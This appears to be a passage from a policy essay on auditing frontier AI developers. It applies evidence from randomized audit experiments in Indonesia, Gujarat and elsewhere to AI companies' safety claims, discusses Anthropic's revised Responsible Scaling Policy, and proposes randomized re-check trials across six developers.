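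Trials with human novices are also too expensive to repeat routinely. An auditor could instead attend a few sessions unannounced and regrade a random sample of the participants' work. These checks would expose invented results or biased grading, but they wouldn't show whether a second group of novices would have performed the same way.

An authority might hold separate random draws for claims that are cheap to check and claims that are expensive to check. If all claims were in one draw, an auditor on a fixed budget would be tempted to skip the expensive checks, such as those on human trials, and developers would learn that nobody does them.

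### Secrets and dangerous questions

Developers have good reasons to protect unreleased models, customer data and security measures, but most re-checks don't require the auditor to take any of this away. She can run a test on the developer's premises without moving the model weights, and a file's digital fingerprint doesn't reveal its contents. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarize or analyse information too sensitive to share directly, although the auditor would need some way to check the AI's work.

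If an auditor runs her test on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to record her private questions and train its next model on them. To guard against this, she could use each set of questions only once, or run the test on computers that neither side controls alone.

Tests of dangerous knowledge need tighter limits on publication. A published list of questions about making a pathogen more infectious, with the model's best answers, could help the people the test is meant to stop. Navaie proposes a four-level scale of disclosure for safety research and a procedure for deciding disputes about hazardous information. An authority could similarly publish less about more dangerous tests.

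| Claim | How the auditor could check it | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a coding or reasoning test | Repeat it with the developer's setup and her own | Both scores and all settings |
| Result of a cyberattack test | Repeat it on an isolated network | Both scores, but no working attack |
| Score on a hazardous biology test | A vetted team repeats it on secure computers | Whether the team confirmed the score, and whether the model passed the threshold |
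| Result of a trial with novices | Regrade a random sample of the records | How many records she regraded and how many grades were wrong |

The random draw should include dangerous tests, because developers have the most to gain from a low score on them and outsiders are least likely to notice a problem. The public can also check less of the auditor's work on these tests, so the authority should have a second vetted team repeat a larger share of the biology checks than of the coding checks, and publish how often the two teams agreed.

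## How far do these results carry over to AI developers?

The evidence for using random re-checks, assigned auditors and surprise inspections at frontier developers comes from experiments on road builders, factories, taxpayers and fish sellers. Where a result follows from an incentive that AI companies share, the effect will probably go in the same direction, but its size may differ because it depends on what auditors can prove and who acts on the findings. AI developers can also rewrite a commitment before an auditor checks it, which the experiments mostly ruled out.

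### What happens when a program moves

*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) found that the effects of development programs vary widely from study to study. Vivalt used 635 papers to compare 20 kinds of program, including cash payments, bed nets and small loans. According to *Generalisability*, a guide to interpreting trials, using one study to predict whether a similar program would raise or lower the same outcome elsewhere would give the right answer about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A prediction of the size of the effect would typically be off by about 249%.

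Some programs were much more predictable. In Vivalt's 2019 slides, which use an earlier version of the analysis, the success rate was 90% or more for bed nets against malaria and for cash payments that encourage school enrolment, but only slightly above 50% for most outcomes of small loans and financial training. Like payments that depend on behaviour, audits attach a consequence to a particular act. That is mildly encouraging, but none of the 20 programs was an audit.

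Geographic distance seems to matter less than one might expect. *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?* includes a comment, apparently by Vivalt herself, that a result from Kenya doesn't generalize very well even to Kenya. The two Ugandan clinic trials, which had different results, are consistent with this. The distance between Java and California is therefore a weak objection by itself, and differences in how a program works are more serious.

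One such difference is who runs the program. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) studied 192 schools while the government was preparing to hire 18,000 teachers on short contracts. A lottery gave 64 schools a teacher managed by the charity World Vision, 64 a teacher managed by the education ministry, and 64 no extra teacher. Both groups of teachers had the same contracts. The charity's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, while the ministry's had no detectable effect.

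The ministry supervised its teachers less closely than the charity did. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* reports that monitors visited 85% of the ministry's schools, compared with 96% of the charity's, and that the ministry's teachers waited longer for late pay. The national teachers' union also fought the program and demanded permanent jobs. Teachers in the ministry's group became less likely to believe that keeping their job depended on their performance. Bold and colleagues are more tentative about these explanations than about the gap.

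The reform of Gujarat's auditors is the audit experiment most exposed to this problem. Researchers assigned the auditors and organized the back-checks, which stalled after the state took over. The Indonesian and Brazilian results are less exposed because government agencies did the auditing.

AI companies could act as the Kenyan union did. California and New York both dropped audit requirements before passing their laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A legislature could easily adopt an audit system without the parts that made it work.

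Published effects may also be larger than the true ones. *Generalisability* describes a comparison of "nudges", small changes meant to influence people's choices. Nudges in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, but those tested by two American nudge units raised it by only 1.4 points. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the gap. Audit researchers have published some disappointing results, such as the extra inspections in Gujarat, but nobody knows how many others they have not published.

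### Few companies and no agreed measure

Having few frontier developers probably makes violations easier to detect but harder to punish. An authority can audit every developer, learn their systems, and keep track of which ones have misled it. But the auditor has to keep working with the same few companies, and a government may hesitate to punish a company whose models it uses. The Javanese villages had no such power over their auditors.

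Measurement is a bigger problem. Olken's engineers could dig up a road and weigh the rock, but there is no agreed way to measure how safe a model is. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety framework in February, it said its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models also tend to appear before such studies finish.

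This weakens the comparison with roads for claims about safety, but much less for claims about what the developer did. Whether the developer ran a particular test on a particular model is still a question of fact. The danger is that auditors will check only such facts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for a roughly annual outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

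Anthropic's review of its first year shows why counting deviations could mislead. The company reported in 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, according to its log of policy changes (2026). On a checklist, each would count as one deviation. The weak testing matters far more than the delay, although Anthropic judged that neither had created much risk.

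Average improvements can also mislead, because one AI developer could account for most of the danger. If audits reduce theft in most villages, a country gets better roads even if theft continues unchanged in a few. But suppose broken commitments create a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster at each of five developers and a 5% chance at a sixth. Audits that halve the risk at the first five and change nothing at the sixth would lower the total risk only from about 5.5% to 5.25%. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator was willing to close them. An AI authority without a comparable threat shouldn't expect the same pattern.

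AI also changes faster than roads or factories. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. This makes an audit of a particular model less valuable than an audit of a road, though an audit of lasting habits, such as record-keeping, loses less of its value.

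### When the developer can change the promise

The villages in Olken's study designed their own roads, but they fixed the design and budget before they learned about the audits. In Gujarat, the plants had no say in the pollution limits. These experiments therefore couldn't show what happens when the audited party responds by promising less. The closest evidence is from Chile, where officials moved purchases to a procedure with fewer audit checks.

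Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers its legal duties under California's SB 53, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. When Anthropic published the framework in December 2025, it said the voluntary policy could go beyond the law or differ from it. It also praised SB 53 for preventing developers from quietly abandoning their transparency practices.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The old version had implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep the risks of its models acceptable. The new one dropped that commitment and turned some of the strongest safeguards, including security against state-backed thieves, into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. The old policy also had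 an escape clause in a footnote for cases where competitors lacked similar protections.

Gallagher, whose organization tracks such changes, thinks Anthropic is minimizing what the law can enforce. She argues that an auditor would probably find that the company had followed its compliance framework, because it designed the framework to be easy to meet. She concludes that companies shouldn't write the standards auditors use to judge them.

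Anthropic gives different reasons for keeping legal duties in separate documents. It says this lets the voluntary policy concentrate on the gravest risks, and that laws define those risks differently. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, which the revised policy no longer lists, so it isn't simply a shorter copy of the policy.

Anthropic's main argument for the revision is that one careful company can't make the industry safe by itself. If it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic also found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected, and thought some of the higher safeguards might be impossible without help from governments. It said that defining those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily would have defeated their purpose.

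Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds a reason that bears directly on audits: there was pressure to declare models below the old thresholds. The threat of a pause greatly increased g, the gain from a false report in the deterrence condition. Without that threat, a developer loses less by reporting honestly. Karnofsky, who led the revision and was giving his own views, expects the new risk reports to be more candid for this reason. Anthropic promised to publish one every three to six months, along with a roadmap of public but non-binding safety goals.

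Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later viewed it more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added reporting, and that the reports rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

Anthropic's reasons are plausible, and so is Gallagher's worry about where such changes lead. Whatever the company's motives, a compliance rate doesn't show which commitments were dropped. If a developer keeps every promise in 2025, drops the hardest one, and keeps every remaining promise in 2026, its compliance rate is 100% in both years. An audit report should therefore list every commitment that the developer removed, weakened or strengthened since the last audit. The list could be long, since six versions of Anthropic's policy applied in turn between January and early July 2026, though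 most of the later changes were small.

A stronger remedy is to have someone else write the minimum standard. Gallagher points to American accounting, where a nonprofit board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Anthropic writes in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. By June, the company was also calling for government power to block dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

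### Which lessons depend only on incentives?

The best argument that these results carry over to AI developers is that very different groups responded similarly. Danish taxpayers, Chilean fish sellers and Brazilian officials all changed their behaviour when they faced a greater risk of getting caught. Gujarat's audit firms reported more honestly at some plants than at others when the incentives differed. An AI company has lawyers to calculate its risks, so it should, if anything, respond more consistently than the fish sellers did.

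A sceptic can accept all this and still expect AI audits to fail. Incentives matter in every setting, but their size varies, and more audits may not deter a developer that gains far more from breaking a commitment than it would lose to the largest fine. The sceptic could add that developers choose many of their own commitments, and that the evidence on whether they kept the most important ones will often be ambiguous.

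Both arguments can be right, because the first is about the direction of a response and the second is about whether it will be large enough to matter. Roughly speaking, some lessons from the experiments are also about direction and others about size.

| Lesson | What it depends on | Would it hold for AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors who fear losing a client soften their reports | Incentives | Very likely |
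| Firms prepare for checks they can predict | Incentives | Very likely |
| Findings that cost the violator nothing deter little | Incentives | Very likely, though lost customers or staff count as a cost |
| Violations move to places auditors don't check | Mostly incentives | Likely where moving them is cheap |
| Certain audits cut missing money by about eight points | Penalties and records in Javanese villages | The direction perhaps, but not the number |
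| A modest chance of an audit achieves much of what certainty would | How people perceive risk | Unknown for companies with legal departments |
| Inspectors choose targets better than a lottery does | Warning signs that firms can't easily hide | Less likely, since developers supply most of the signs |
| People without audit powers catch little | What they can see and whom they can tell | Partly, since AI has specialist watchdogs |

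An authority can act on the first four lessons now. For the others, it needs evidence from AI developers themselves.

### Experiments with half a dozen companies

Evidence on how AI developers would respond to different kinds of oversight still comes mostly from models and simulations. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), language models play the strategy teams of six AI companies, along with a regulator and investors, over 40 simulated months. Keeping test questions private brought most scores closer to what customers experienced, but moved a few further away. Dave and colleagues call the simulation a generator of hypotheses rather than a predictor. They chose many of its rules themselves, including what customers want, so it can't show how a real company would behave.

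An experiment that randomly assigned independent auditors to three of six developers, and left the other three with auditors they chose, would be almost useless statistically, because the three most careful developers would be in the same group one time in ten.

Collecting more data from each company would help less than it seems, because claims from one company tend to resemble each other. The same people and habits produce them. Suppose six developers each make 100 claims. If the correlation between claims from the same company were only 0.05, the 600 claims would provide about as much information as 100 independent ones.

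A better design would randomize claims within each company. Before testing begins, the developer would list its planned tests, and a lottery would assign half of them to a guaranteed re-check and the rest to a 5% chance of one. The developer would know which tests were in each half. After it published its results, a separate team would re-run an equal share of both halves to count false claims, much as Olken's engineers measured the roads separately from the auditors. The most serious claims would stay out of the lottery, since an authority should check those every time.

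If 10% of claims were false when a re-check was unlikely and 5% were false when it was certain, the researchers would need to examine about 430 claims in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six developers with 100 claims each would provide only 300 per half, which would lower the chance to about 65%. Two years of reports would raise it to about 90%.

The developer might move its best staff to the tests it knew the auditor would repeat, which would make re-checks look more effective than they were. It might instead become more careful about everything, which would hide the benefit of re-checks. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing releases to have either 20% or 80% of their tests marked for re-checking, then seeing whether the unmarked claims were better or worse when more tests were marked.

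A lottery could also set inspection dates, deciding in which weeks inspectors announce their visits and in which they arrive unannounced. Six developers provide 312 company-weeks a year, and researchers could compare security logs from the two kinds of weeks. Weeks at the same company aren't independent either, because better security in one week may last into the next, so the effective sample would be smaller than 312.

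An authority could study auditors by borrowing the most revealing comparison from Gujarat. One developer would choose an evaluation group, a lottery would assign the same group to another developer, and a second team would repeat part of the group's work at both. With so few evaluation groups, the result would be suggestive at best. Researchers could get a larger sample from companies that build products on frontier models, but those companies have less to hide about biological weapons and less power over their auditors.

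Brundage and colleagues call for immediate investment in auditing pilots, and adding a lottery to a pilot would cost little. Randomized pilots would also avoid much of the problem that Vivalt studied, which is generalizing from one setting to another. Olken had to assume that other villages resembled his, but a trial on the six leading developers would cover most of the companies that an authority wants to understand. Those developers might still behave better while researchers were watching, and the leading companies could be different in five years.

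No such trial could measure disasters directly. If each of six developers had a 1% chance of causing one each year, the researchers would wait about 17 years on average for the first. They would have to count false claims, missing records and security lapses instead, and assume that a developer with fewer of these is less likely to cause a disaster.
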